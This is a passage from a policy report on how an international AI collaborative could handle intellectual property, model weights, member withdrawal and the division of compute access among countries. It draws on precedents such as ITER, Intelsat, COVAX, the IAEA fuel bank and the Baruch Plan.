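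The boundary between background and foreground would also cause problems. ITER treats anything a partner develops outside the agreement as background, even if the partner develops it after the project has started. An AI company that kept its own research team could therefore take an idea from the joint work, turn it into a discovery in-house, and bring it to the joint laboratory as private property. To reduce this risk, each partner could deposit a dated description of its methods with an independent custodian before joining, so that the laboratory could check later claims against it.

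The ITER agreement also exempts members from transferring technology when their national export controls forbid it. The United States would probably want the same exemption in any AI project it joined. Another member could then hold a valid licence to the weights and still be unable to receive them.

### Four ways of holding a model

The Oxford Martin group leaves the founders to decide whether to license their models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these methods.

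| Arrangement | Who can adapt the model | Who can sell it | If a member leaves | If the company that brought the methods leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to members | Each member, on its own machines | Members and the firms they approve, within the licence | It keeps its copy only if the licence survives withdrawal | Members keep the model, but need a lasting licence to the methods to train another |
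| Central operation | The operator, or members that fine-tune on its machines | The operator | It loses the service | The operator keeps the weights, but may lose the methods and key staff |
| Open release | Anyone | Anyone, unless the licence forbids it | It keeps the published model, as everyone does | The published model stays available, but unpublished methods may not |
| Mixture | Anyone for open models, and members or the operator for the rest | Anyone for open models, and licence holders or the operator for the rest | It keeps the open models and may lose the newest | Members keep finished models, but may struggle to train the next |

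The Oxford Martin group suggests that each member's licensing rights could depend on what it contributes. A large contributor might license the model to companies abroad, while a small one could use it only in its own country. Members could divide commercial rights this way, but not the weights, because half of a model's weights would be useless.

Tan and colleagues want each country's AI company in the "Airbus for AI" to own its adapted version of the shared base model. That ownership would be weak if the company's licence to the base model could end. A Spanish company's version, for example, would consist mostly of the base model's weights, slightly altered, so the company could hardly use it without rights to the base model. It would need a permanent licence to the base model or an open one.

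### What a departing country would keep

Suppose a private laboratory joins a collaborative and brings a training method that uses $1 billion of computing per model. Engineers from Canada, Spain and Sweden improve the method and cut the cost to $700 million, and then Sweden withdraws.

The laboratory still owns its original method, which is background property. The improvement is foreground property, and its owner depends on the rules the members chose. If they copied Intelsat and the engineers worked under the laboratory's contract, the laboratory would own the improvement. If they copied ITER, each party could own what it had created, and Swedish law would determine whether Sweden's part belonged to the government or to its citizens. Under a contract like Fusion for Energy's, the collaborative and the laboratory would jointly own the improvement.

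None of these answers would help Sweden much on its own, because the improvement only makes the laboratory's method cheaper, and Sweden could not use it without a licence to that method. Sweden should therefore bargain harder over access to the background than over its share of the foreground.

If the collaborative had licensed the weights to its members, Sweden could keep running and adapting its current model, provided the licence was irrevocable, but it would receive no later versions. If the agreement required Sweden to delete its copy, the other members would have no reliable way to check that it had.

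Under central operation, Swedish ministries would lose the service on the day the withdrawal took effect. They would be in much the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, but with more warning. Under open release, Sweden would keep the same published model as everybody else and the right to sell services based on it. But if the collaborative had published only the weights, Sweden would still lack the training method. If the collaborative combined the two approaches, Sweden might lose access to this year's model but keep last year's open one.

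In every case, the Swedish engineers would go home knowing how the method worked. The laboratory could require them to keep it confidential and pay them not to join a rival for a year, but they would still have the knowledge. If Sweden had contributed health records for training, the collaborative could delete the files but could not easily remove what the model had learned from them. Retraining the model without the records would cost $700 million. The founding agreement should therefore say that a member's permission to use its data in a finished model continues after it withdraws, and members with strict privacy laws would have to check that they could agree to this.

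#### Notice and money

A member of ITER can give notice to withdraw only after the agreement has been in force for ten years, and the host can't withdraw at all. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, one to two years after notice. The departing member must still pay its share of construction costs, but it keeps the rights it has already acquired.

When Intelsat replaced its interim agreements in 1973, it bought out the members whose countries had not joined the permanent organisation. It multiplied each one's share by the value of the system and subtracted what the member owed. Under that formula, a member that held 3% of a $20 billion project and owed $100 million would receive $500 million. An AI laboratory would struggle to make such payments because its chips would be losing value quickly, its members would disagree about what the model was worth, and it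 would have to find the cash just as it lost a contributor.

Keeping the departing member's money seems better, but few finance ministers would sign a ten-year commitment, during which the chips would be replaced twice. A collaborative could ask for a shorter commitment and promise that departing members would keep a licence to every model finished before they gave notice. It should also stop sharing new secrets with members once they give notice. Otherwise a country could spend up to two more years learning methods it planned to use elsewhere.

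Petropoulos and colleagues would allow members to expel a country for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission. Expulsion should end that country's licences, because otherwise the country would lose no more than if it had simply withdrawn. Expulsion would not recover secrets the country had already passed on.

### When the company leaves

A company can leave by going bankrupt, ending its contract or selling itself to a foreign buyer. Tan and colleagues cite Silo AI, a Finnish developer that built up its expertise with help from publicly funded Finnish and European supercomputers. The American chipmaker AMD bought it for $665 million in 2024.

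A collaborative could protect itself by requiring a permanent licence to the company's methods and a full copy of them held by an independent custodian, who would release it if the company left or changed owners. The company would probably charge more for these terms. The members would also need people who had used the methods, since a written description would leave out much of what the company's engineers knew.

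They should settle these terms before they depend on the company. After Intelsat became a private company, an intergovernmental body called ITSO continued to protect rights that the member states held in common, including the right to use certain radio frequencies from particular positions in orbit. According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026), a treaty amendment now protects those rights if the company gives them up, misuses them or goes bankrupt. The amendment came too late for several positions. In the most recent case, the national authority responsible for a position asked to cancel that position's registration four days before the amendment took effect.

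### The case for giving the model away

Many of these disputes would disappear if the collaborative published its weights. No member could lose the finished model by leaving, and no foreign buyer could take it away. Tan and colleagues also make an economic case for open weights. A model is non-rival, meaning that one country's use of the weights leaves just as much for everyone else. Once ten governments have paid for a model, charging schools or small firms in an eleventh country to use it would only keep some of them from benefiting. Private developers cannot collect payment for all of these wider benefits, so they invest too little in open models and restrict access too much.

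The obvious objection to releasing the weights openly is that the laboratory may not recover its training costs. Tan and colleagues themselves call open source "a mode of production, not a business model". Suppose running a model costs $0.50 per million tokens and the laboratory adds $1 to recover its training costs. A cloud company could download the weights and offer the same service for $0.60. Tan and colleagues also warn that running open models at scale takes substantial investment, so market power still tends to go to the largest cloud companies. European taxpayers might therefore pay for the training while American firms earn most of the profit.

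Governments could answer that they never expected training to pay for itself, just as CERN's members don't expect to sell its discoveries. They could also reserve each new model for members for six months before publishing it. Tan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could let an AI utility earn a return on new computing clusters only if the utility published more weights. Its customers would then pay for the training through regulated prices. But those customers would be free to leave, and competitors could offer the same open weights for less.

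Free release would also weaken the reason to join, because countries would receive the model without paying for membership. Membership would have to offer something more, whether a vote on future models, early access, better support for a country's languages or jobs for its researchers. These benefits are real, but they probably would not persuade every government to keep paying for the most expensive training runs.

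Secrecy might protect revenue only briefly. Tan and colleagues think that distillation, or copying a model by training another on its answers, undermines even companies that keep their models closed. A contract can forbid distillation, but the laboratory would have to detect it and enforce the contract in another country. The copy may be less capable, and the copier doesn't learn how the original laboratory trained its model. The collaborative might therefore lose its advantage in any one model within months but keep its advantage in knowing how to train the next one for longer.

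The security objection is harder to answer, because nobody can recall published weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. Petropoulos and colleagues propose changing the form of ownership as models become more capable. Their laboratory would publish its early models. When publication became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified companies, which would help fund its research and sell services to the public. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and run the model itself.

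This plan makes sense as a security policy, but it conflicts with a government's main reason for joining. A country that wanted a model no one could switch off would have one only in the early years, when the models were least valuable. By the time the models were powerful enough to affect its security, the country would again be sending requests to someone else's data centre. Unlike Anthropic's foreign customers, it would have a vote in the institution that ran the data centre, but it would no longer have its own copy. Members who care most about having their own copy should negotiate for secure copies in several countries before the first training run, because a laboratory with a dangerous model would have good reasons to refuse them later.

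## How access would be divided among countries

A member that keeps its own copy of the weights still needs computers to run them, and most members would own too few. They would rely on shared capacity that the collaborative had bought or built, so the founding agreement would have to set how much each member could use and which members would have priority when it ran short.

### What is scarce

Copying a finished model costs very little, but a data centre can answer only a limited number of requests at once. Heavy use by one member's tax offices may therefore slow the service for another's clinics. Capacity left unused overnight cannot be saved for later, so members should lend each other whatever they are not using.

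Ordinary chatbots seldom need rationing. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) observes that markets have already spread some consumer versions of AI widely around the world. The newest models are harder to get. In April 2026, when about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies. *White House worried about compute limits* (The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal) reports that one concern was the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Officials also believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and feared that more users would limit the government's access.

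Early access is scarce for different reasons. A developer could release a model everywhere on the same day, but may want to test it with a few users first, and some customers value early access mainly because their rivals don't have the model yet. Support staff are also limited, and a ministry connecting a model to its records may need weeks of help from an engineer, preferably one who speaks its language.

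Someone will ration access to frontier AI whether or not there is a rule for dividing it. In *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions*, The Indian Express reported that when the US government let selected American organisations return to Mythos 5 in June 2026, a lawyer at a free-speech organisation complained that no one knew how the government had chosen them. Sam Altman also objected to the government choosing a company's customers.

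A collaborative could divide capacity among users or among countries. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes both routes. In the first, users would send requests directly to the joint project, which would have to decide, for example, whether a Spanish hospital's request came before a Swedish school's. In the second, the project would transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each member state, which would fine-tune it and serve local users. Each country could then set its own priorities.

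### Six possible rules

Dividing access by contribution gives members what they paid for, encourages them to pay more, and is easy to explain to taxpayers. The main objection is that it gives the most to the countries that could most easily have bought access themselves. Members that contribute something other than money would need their entitlement in writing. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that in late June 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the US government was still restricting their access to the best American models.

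Giving each country an equal share would treat governments as equals, as most international organisations do when they count votes. It would also suit needs that barely depend on a country's size, since a small country needs a cybersecurity team and a tax authority just as a large one does. But it would give each person in a small country far more access than each person in a large one.

Dividing access by population treats people equally, but it would give the largest contributors much less than they paid for. It may also send capacity to places where most people are offline.

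A rule based on need would give priority to the countries with the fewest doctors or the weakest defences against hackers. Such a rule is attractive but hard to apply, because members would have to measure need. A poor country may need more medical advice, while a rich one has more software to protect, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. Members would argue for whichever measure favoured them.

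Selling capacity to the highest bidder would avoid that argument, because buyers would have to show how much they valued it. But bids also depend on the bidder's income. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. They suggest that a developer could charge more in rich countries and less in poor ones, as Netflix and Microsoft do, or auction access with a low minimum price. Users in rich countries might pretend to be elsewhere to get the lower price. As of early 2025, no leading developer had adopted such a scheme.

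The last rule ranks uses by their value to society, so that diagnosing patients comes before writing advertisements. It should do the most good per unit of access, but somebody has to judge the uses, and a plausible test can be unfair. For example, Anthropic estimated that for most of its new Mythos partners, an attack could affect 100 million people. If that were the test, the electricity grid of a country with five million people could not qualify, even if an attack would leave the whole country without power.

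### A thousand units for three members

Suppose three members share 1,000 units of capacity that cost $1 billion a year. Country A has 50 million people and pays 60% of the cost. B has 150 million and pays 30%, and C has 300 million and pays 10%. The last column of the table shows how much of A's $600 million pays for other members' capacity, at $1 million per unit.

| Rule | A | B | C | A's subsidy to others ($ million) |
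|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 333 | 333 | 333 | 267 |
| Population | 100 | 300 | 600 | 500 |
| Contribution, with a minimum of 0.5 units per million people | 567 | 283 | 150 | 33 |
| One unit per million people, then the rest by contribution | 350 | 300 | 350 | 250 |

If access is divided by contribution, each person in A gets 36 times as much as each person in C. If each country gets an equal share, the ratio falls to six. B has 30% of the people and pays 30% of the cost, so it gets 300 units whether access is divided by population or by contribution, and it might make a good mediator between A and C.

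The two mixed rules at the bottom of the table both guarantee each member a minimum. The first raises only those members that would otherwise fall below it. C would have received 100 units and is entitled to 150, so A and B give up 50 units in proportion to their shares. The second sets aside 500 units to cover every member's minimum before dividing the rest by contribution. C receives much more under the second rule than under the first, and the difference comes out of A's share.

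A would probably accept paying a subsidy of $33 million but might not accept $250 million. If it could buy capacity elsewhere at the same price, 350 units would cost it $350 million instead of $600 million. Now suppose the members train their own model, with $900 million of the budget going to training and $100 million to running it. To get 350 units on its own, A would have to pay the full $900 million for training plus $35 million to run the model, so membership at $600 million is still much cheaper. A joint laboratory can therefore share more generously than a buyers' club without losing its largest members, provided they want a model of their own.

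If capacity fell from 1,000 units to 600 and the members still received one unit per million people first, only 100 units would be left to divide by contribution. A would get 110 units, B 180 and C 310. A's allocation would fall by 69% and C's by 11%. The minimum would protect C during a shortage, when it needs protection, but A would bear most of the risk and would probably want a limit on that risk. If the minimum were half a unit per million people, still set aside first, A would get 235 units in the shortage, B 180 and C 185.

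Members could also be allowed to sell capacity to each other. If C received 350 units and could use only 200, it might sell the other 150 to A for as much as $150 million. That would be better than leaving them idle, and C could spend the money on electricity or training. But A would pay twice for the same capacity, once through its contribution and once to C. A simpler arrangement would return unused units to the pool and give C credit towards next year's contribution.

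Different kinds of access could follow different rules. Bulk capacity could follow the second mixed rule, with a minimum that A would tolerate. Support engineers might be better divided equally, since connecting a ministry's records takes about as much work in a small country as in a large one. Every member's security teams should get a new model on the same day, because the last country to get it is the easiest target for attackers who already have a similar model.

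### What non-members would get

Countries that contribute nothing have a weaker claim, but Belfield distinguishes two arguments for including them. The moral argument is that everyone should benefit from a technology this powerful. The other is that rich countries could share access in exchange for something. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, poorer countries share in the benefits from their genetic resources. In AI, they might offer to prevent misuse on their territory, which could otherwise harm rich countries too.

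Forethought uses mainly the second argument in its plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". It wants non-members to gain from the project so that they have less reason to steal its models or build unsafe rivals, though it adds that sharing is fairer and would improve people's lives. A non-member in good standing would receive:

- cheap but restricted API access
- the right to trade in AI products
- promises that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
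- a share of the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing.

The draft treaty is less generous about access than the plan. It gives non-members the "ability to purchase" API access to models that the project has chosen to make widely available, but does not guarantee a low price or specify how much capacity they can buy. It also lists the right to buy advanced chips as a benefit for members only, so a non-member could find it hard to replace a poor service with an open-weight model running on its own machines. The treaty also promises a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but does not define "fair".

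The project would divide 5% of its equity equally among countries and another 5% by population. If 200 countries with a combined 8 billion people qualified, each would receive 0.025% of the equity from the equal division, plus 0.000625% per million people.

| | Country with 1 million people | Country with 200 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal half | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Population half | 0.000625% | 0.125% |
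| Total | 0.0256% | 0.15% |
| Income if the project paid out $100 billion | $25.6 million | $150 million |
| Income per person | $25.60 | $0.75 |

The populous country would receive nearly six times as much money but has 200 times as many people, so each of its residents would get about one thirty-fourth as much. Dividing the whole 10% by population would give each person $1.25. The equal half makes the plan attractive to small states, which is useful if the project needs many governments to cooperate. But it is hard to justify as a way of helping poor people.

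The income from the reserved equity would also be modest unless AI became enormously profitable. If the project paid out $10 trillion a year, the populous country would get $75 per person. It would get far more in the scenario Forethought has in mind, where AI can do nearly all human work. The formula also creates an awkward incentive, because countries gain when others lose their good standing. If half the countries, with half the people, lost theirs, the remaining countries' shares would double.

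### How COVAX divided vaccines

The Covid-19 pandemic tested a rule for sharing vaccines when every country wanted them at once. COVAX began in April 2020 as a joint effort by Gavi, UNICEF, the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccine research. It bought vaccines for countries at all income levels.

The WHO's *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines through the COVAX Facility* (2020) set out how the doses would be divided. In the first phase, each country would receive doses in proportion to its population, starting with enough for 3% of its people, roughly enough to cover front-line health and social care workers. More would follow until every country could cover 20%, which would include most older and vulnerable people. If vaccines were still very scarce after that, a second phase would favour countries where the virus was a greater threat or the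 health system was weaker.

Need therefore came second, even though officials could count the disease's victims. WHO (2020) reasoned that nobody knew how the pandemic would develop in each region, and that countries were more likely to join if they knew in advance what they would get. It described the 20% as a minimum.

The number of doses a country could get from COVAX also depended on who paid. According to Gavi's *COVAX explained*, richer countries paid for their own doses and could count on more if they bought further into the scheme. Donors paid for poorer countries, which would receive enough doses for up to 20% of their people if there was money.

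COVAX aimed to deliver up to 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Up to 950 million were for 92 lower-income countries, up to 950 million for countries that paid for their own doses, and 100 million for people such as refugees whom national programmes might miss. Gavi (2023) reports that the lower-income countries had received 830 million doses by the deadline and reached 950 million about two weeks later. By the end of 2022, COVAX had delivered nearly 1.9 billion doses to 146 economies.

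Those totals leave out a serious delay in deliveries. The first doses reached people in lower-income countries in January 2021, only 39 days after vaccination began in rich ones, but deliveries then slowed sharply until August. At the start of 2022, 34 of the 92 countries had still vaccinated less than 10% of their people. In modelling that COVAX commissioned, Imperial College London estimated that vaccines had prevented 6.5 million deaths in the 92 countries by late 2021. COVAX had supplied 24% of the doses but accounted for only 13% of the deaths prevented. Late delivery is one likely reason, because a dose that arrives after a wave of infection saves fewer lives.

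Even so, the poorest countries would have done much worse without COVAX. It supplied 82% of the doses that low-income countries received in 2021.

### Why separate contracts weakened the pool

According to 2020 slides from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), governments could buy vaccines through COVAX, in regional groups or alone. Rich countries could afford to negotiate alone, and many did. Manufacturers could make only a limited number of doses in early 2021, so doses promised to individual governments were unavailable to COVAX. COVAX had contracts too, but they did not help much because other buyers were ahead in the queue. Gavi blames "vaccine hoarding" by wealthier countries for some of the delay.

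The delivery figures suggest that rich countries depended little on COVAX. About 90% of the doses it delivered by the end of 2022 went to lower-income economies, leaving some 190 million for everyone else. COVAX had planned to deliver 950 million doses to self-financing countries by the end of 2021. Once rich countries had their own supply, they had less reason to care whether COVAX's doses came on time.

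Export controls also hurt COVAX, which relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. A severe wave of infection struck India in the spring of 2021, and in April its government effectively banned vaccine exports. Hundreds of millions of doses meant for COVAX went to Indians instead. Gavi cites an estimate that India's vaccination campaign prevented 3.6 million deaths that year, so it is hard to imagine any government in that position allowing exports.

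Money and preparation also came late. When large shipments finally arrived, some countries lacked the staff and funds to use them quickly.

### Which of these problems AI would share

Rich countries would probably sign separate contracts with AI developers, as they did with vaccine makers. A rich member could reserve a developer's best capacity for itself and join the collaborative only as a backup. It would have even less reason to rely on the pool than it had with vaccines, because a buyer can test an AI model before paying for it. In 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so buying through COVAX made a country less likely to end up with nothing.

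Export controls have already recurred, with the American order of June 2026. The White House's refusal in April is in some ways closer to India's ban, because the government was partly protecting its own supply. India had lives at stake, but a country that believed its banks were under attack might feel similar urgency.

Countries would also struggle to use what they received, for the reasons Ho and colleagues gave in 2023. A collaborative could start training staff before the capacity arrived, which COVAX had little time to do.

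Producing a new vaccine in another country takes a factory and many months, whereas a developer can copy an AI model to a foreign data centre in hours if its government allows it. Local shortages of AI access should therefore be easier to relieve than vaccine shortages. But demand for vaccines falls once most people have had their doses, and the shortage that crippled COVAX eased within about two years. AI users have no such limit and may use up any new capacity by giving the model longer tasks, so a collaborative might always need its sharing rule.

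The collaborative could adopt some of Gavi's remedies. Gavi wants manufacturers to disclose their order books, so that everyone can see when poorer buyers are being pushed back. It also wants emergency money ready before a crisis and more production in regions such as Africa. Similarly, AI developers would report how much capacity they had promised and to whom, and the collaborative would hold cash in reserve and have some of its data centres outside the developer's home country. Those data centres would be the most expensive measure, and would protect members only if those members also held the model weights.

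A guaranteed minimum needs a penalty for missing it. COVAX's 20% was called a floor, but it depended on donations and deliveries. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7 to establish enforceable guarantees of access to critical AI technology, including compute, data and models. One modest version would require a supplier that missed the minimum to pay for an open-weight service until it could make up the shortfall. No contract could make a government lift an export ban, but the clinics could use the open-weight service in the meantime.

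### Access or a share of the profits

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three ways a country can share in the benefits of foreign AI. It can use the AI, receive some of the money the AI earns, or receive the chips, data and skills needed to build AI. Money is more flexible than access, because a health ministry could spend $10 million on a model or on nurses, but could use $10 million worth of tokens only to run the model. Access is more useful when the service is rationed. During the 18 days of the American order, a health ministry outside the United States could not have bought the use of Fable 5 at any price.

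A supplier can cut off access or future payments, but a country keeps the money it has already received. However, access can begin as soon as there is a model to share, while a developer that reinvests all its earnings may have no profit to share for years.

Companies have little reason to give away profits voluntarily. The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, would have AI developers promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Such a promise is easier to make while the profits seem remote than to keep once they arrive. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. Governments also have a poor record of giving. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023.

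Other countries might therefore prefer to collect the money themselves. *Position* (2026) proposes "token taxes" on AI use, which would let a country without AI companies raise revenue from foreign ones. A 5% tax on the $960 million service in the earlier example would bring in $48 million a year. But the developer might add the tax to its price, and the poorest countries would raise the least because they use AI the least.

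The legal claim to a share of profits is also unsettled. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that countries other than the one where a developer has its headquarters also have a legitimate claim, because workers, data, energy and minerals from many countries help create the value. It lists royalties, taxes withheld where the income arises, and internationally governed funds as possible responses, without choosing among them. A collaborative could avoid some of this dispute by writing the shares into its founding agreement, as Forethought proposes.

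*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) proposes combining redistribution of the gains with technology transfer and training, while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. This makes sense because neither money nor access replaces the other. A country whose call-centre workers lose their jobs to foreign AI needs income to support them, which API access for its ministries will not provide. But if hackers are attacking its hospitals, it needs access to a frontier model that week to help defend them.

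Someone would still have to decide who received the money within each country. Governments might absorb the payments into their general budgets, or officials might steal them. Paying individuals directly would bypass their government and may be impractical for small sums. If each of the 200 million people in the earlier example were due $0.75 a year, sending the money could easily cost more than the payment itself.

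## Conditions of membership and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Besides charging for access to frontier AI, a collaborative could require members to test models before release, report serious incidents, limit military uses of AI, or stop companies on their territory from training powerful models in secret. Ho and colleagues suggested offering access as a reward to countries that accept such rules. The collaborative would also have to keep its models away from people who would use them to do harm. These aims conflict because restricting a model makes access to it less valuable as a reward.

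### Access as a reward for keeping rules

The argument for using access this way rests on four premises. A country must gain more from access than it gives up by following the rules, and it must be unable to get something as good elsewhere. Other members must be able to see when it breaks a rule and be willing to cut it off.

Suppose access is worth $500 million a year more to a country than the best alternative, and the penalty for breaking a rule is a two-year suspension, which would cost the country $1 billion. The country could save $200 million by letting local companies skip their safety tests. If inspectors catch 40% of offenders and the members suspend three-quarters of those caught, the country has a 30% chance of suspension and an expected loss of $300 million, so it does better to obey. But if any one of the value of access, the chance of being caught or the chance of suspension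 once caught fell by half, the expected loss would be $150 million, less than the country would save by breaking the rule.

The scramble for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 showed that governments value some kinds of access highly. But the countries that most need access are rarely the ones whose conduct matters most for safety. Malawi, for example, would lose nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, whereas the United States and China could train one and don't need access to anyone else's.

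Market access might influence them more. Ho and colleagues point out that states close their airspace to flights from countries that the UN's aviation agency hasn't certified. Members of a collaborative could similarly refuse to import AI from countries without certified safety rules, which would matter to a country that wanted to sell its models abroad. Smaller countries matter too, because they can host data centres. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield worries about "compute havens", whose lax rules would attract AI developers much as tax havens attract companies.

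Open-weight models are the strongest reason to doubt the premise that countries can't get access elsewhere. A suspended country that switched to one would lose only a few months of progress for most purposes, though probably more in cybersecurity. A superpower could also offer the country a separate deal with fewer conditions.

Belfield would attach the conditions to chips, which, unlike model weights, cannot be downloaded. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that an international agency had certified as following safety rules. Buyers could not easily stockpile chips, because each generation is soon outdated. But the agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips. A country that had lost its certification could still run an open-weight model for its ministries on older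 hardware, so the threat of losing access to new chips would deter unapproved frontier training more than ordinary misuse.

Inspectors could also detect frontier training more easily than misuse. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Members could keep a register of advanced chips and audit a random sample. They could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply, which would take longer if someone had moved the chip to another continent. None of this would reveal what a government did with a finished model. An intelligence agency looking for vulnerabilities in a rival's power grid would send the model much the same requests as an engineer trying to fix them.

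Inspections can miss even large projects. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Companies may also resist inspections. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI developers would have the same fear.

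Members may not act on a breach even when everyone can see it. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but the United States was still approving fuel shipments to an Indian power station in 1980, although India refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspection. In 2008 the main supplier countries exempted India from their export rule, largely because they wanted better relations with it. A collaborative would face similar pressure if an important member broke the rules. In the earlier example of sharing 1,000 units of capacity, suspending country A would leave the budget $600 million short.

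The threat of withdrawing access also gives governments little reason to adopt expensive safety rules if they expect that they could lose access without breaking any rules. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost access this way in June 2026.

### The nuclear fuel bank

Most countries with nuclear power stations buy low-enriched uranium from abroad to fuel them. Some fear that a supplier will cut them off for political reasons, which gives them a motive, or an excuse, to build their own enrichment plants. With small modifications, such a plant can also make the highly enriched uranium used in weapons. The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to remove the excuse by guaranteeing a supply of last resort.

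The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan, which the agency says is enough to make fuel to power a large city for three years. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, on condition that the IAEA raise another $100 million (Arms Control Association, 2015). The United States gave $49 million, the EU up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and hosts the bank. The IAEA expects the $150 million total to cover the bank's costs for at least 20 years. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, but the first uranium did not arrive until October 2019.

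A country can draw on the bank only if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA sets out:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to one of its power stations.
- It cannot get uranium from the market, another government or any other source.
- The IAEA's latest inspection report found that it had not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections there.
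- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check all its declared nuclear material, and the agreement will cover the new uranium.

The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank and use the uranium only for power-station fuel. It cannot enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's permission.

No country had requested fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank when the plant's operator last commented, in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This is weak evidence for or against the bank's success. In an article about a similar Russian reserve, the broadcaster RFE/RL argued that a fuel bank is most successful if nobody ever uses it, because its existence reassures buyers. But a bank that made no difference would also go unused.

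The bank is also a poor precedent for using access to encourage better behaviour. Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* explains that it was never meant to tempt countries into stricter rules. Countries can draw on it while enriching uranium themselves, and they don't have to sign the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced to give inspectors wider access after its failure in Iraq. Many developing countries suspected that fuel guarantees were a first step towards restricting their nuclear programmes, and members of the Non-Aligned Movement held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board. The bank won approval partly because its conditions added little to what most countries had already accepted.

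Harvey adds that a government wanting the option of building weapons remains unconstrained. Iran is the obvious example. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far beyond what a power station needs. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that negotiators have discussed sending the stockpile to Kazakhstan, but specialists told Al Bayan that the fuel bank has no legal authority to store highly enriched uranium.

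A collaborative could set up an equivalent reserve by keeping a recent model and enough computing capacity to serve members whose supplier had cut them off. At the list price used earlier, serving ten million people for six months would cost $480 million, more than three times what donors gave to fund the fuel bank for 20 years. The model would also need regular replacement because, unlike stored uranium, it would become outdated.

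#### A bond for AI exports

Britain's "enrichment bond", which the IAEA's board approved in March 2011, may be a better model. A supplier government promises to grant export licences for uranium enrichment services if the IAEA certifies that the buyer has kept its non-proliferation commitments. The supplier can still break its promise, and no court would punish it, but Harvey argues that others could then accuse it of making a purely political decision.

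An American bond for AI would promise access to every member certified by a neutral agency. The US government would want an exception for newly discovered dangers, which it could have used in June 2026, when researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bond could therefore allow a short suspension on safety grounds, provided the suspension also applied to American users. An order aimed only at foreigners would break the bond unless the agency had withdrawn their certification.

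### The Baruch Plan

Ho and colleagues also mention a bolder nuclear precedent, the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946. This international body would have owned or controlled the world's uranium mines and the plants that made dangerous nuclear material, and would have licensed individual countries to do safer work. Its early designers wanted to spread the plants around the world so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. Forethought's plan to divide data centres between the United States and its allies is based on a similar idea.

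Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a demand that violators be punished swiftly and that no great power be able to protect them with a veto. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up in stages once inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later, so each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first.

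The Soviet government also objected to losing its veto, expected Western countries to dominate the authority, and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union never agreed. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

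Historians disagree about whether either side wanted a deal. But the offer was weak in any case, because the Soviet Union could get the technology without it. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had obtained much of the American design. Baruch was asking him to give up a bomb he expected to have within years in return for a share in an authority he would not control.

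China would face a similar offer under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI". It could join and buy shares, but to be in good standing it would need permission to train models above a set size, from a body in which the United States would always hold most of the votes. China also already trains strong models of its own. An agreement that began with small, simultaneous steps would have a better chance. For example, each side might open one data centre to inspectors in exchange for one delivery of chips or one period of access to a model.

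### Models that can both protect and harm

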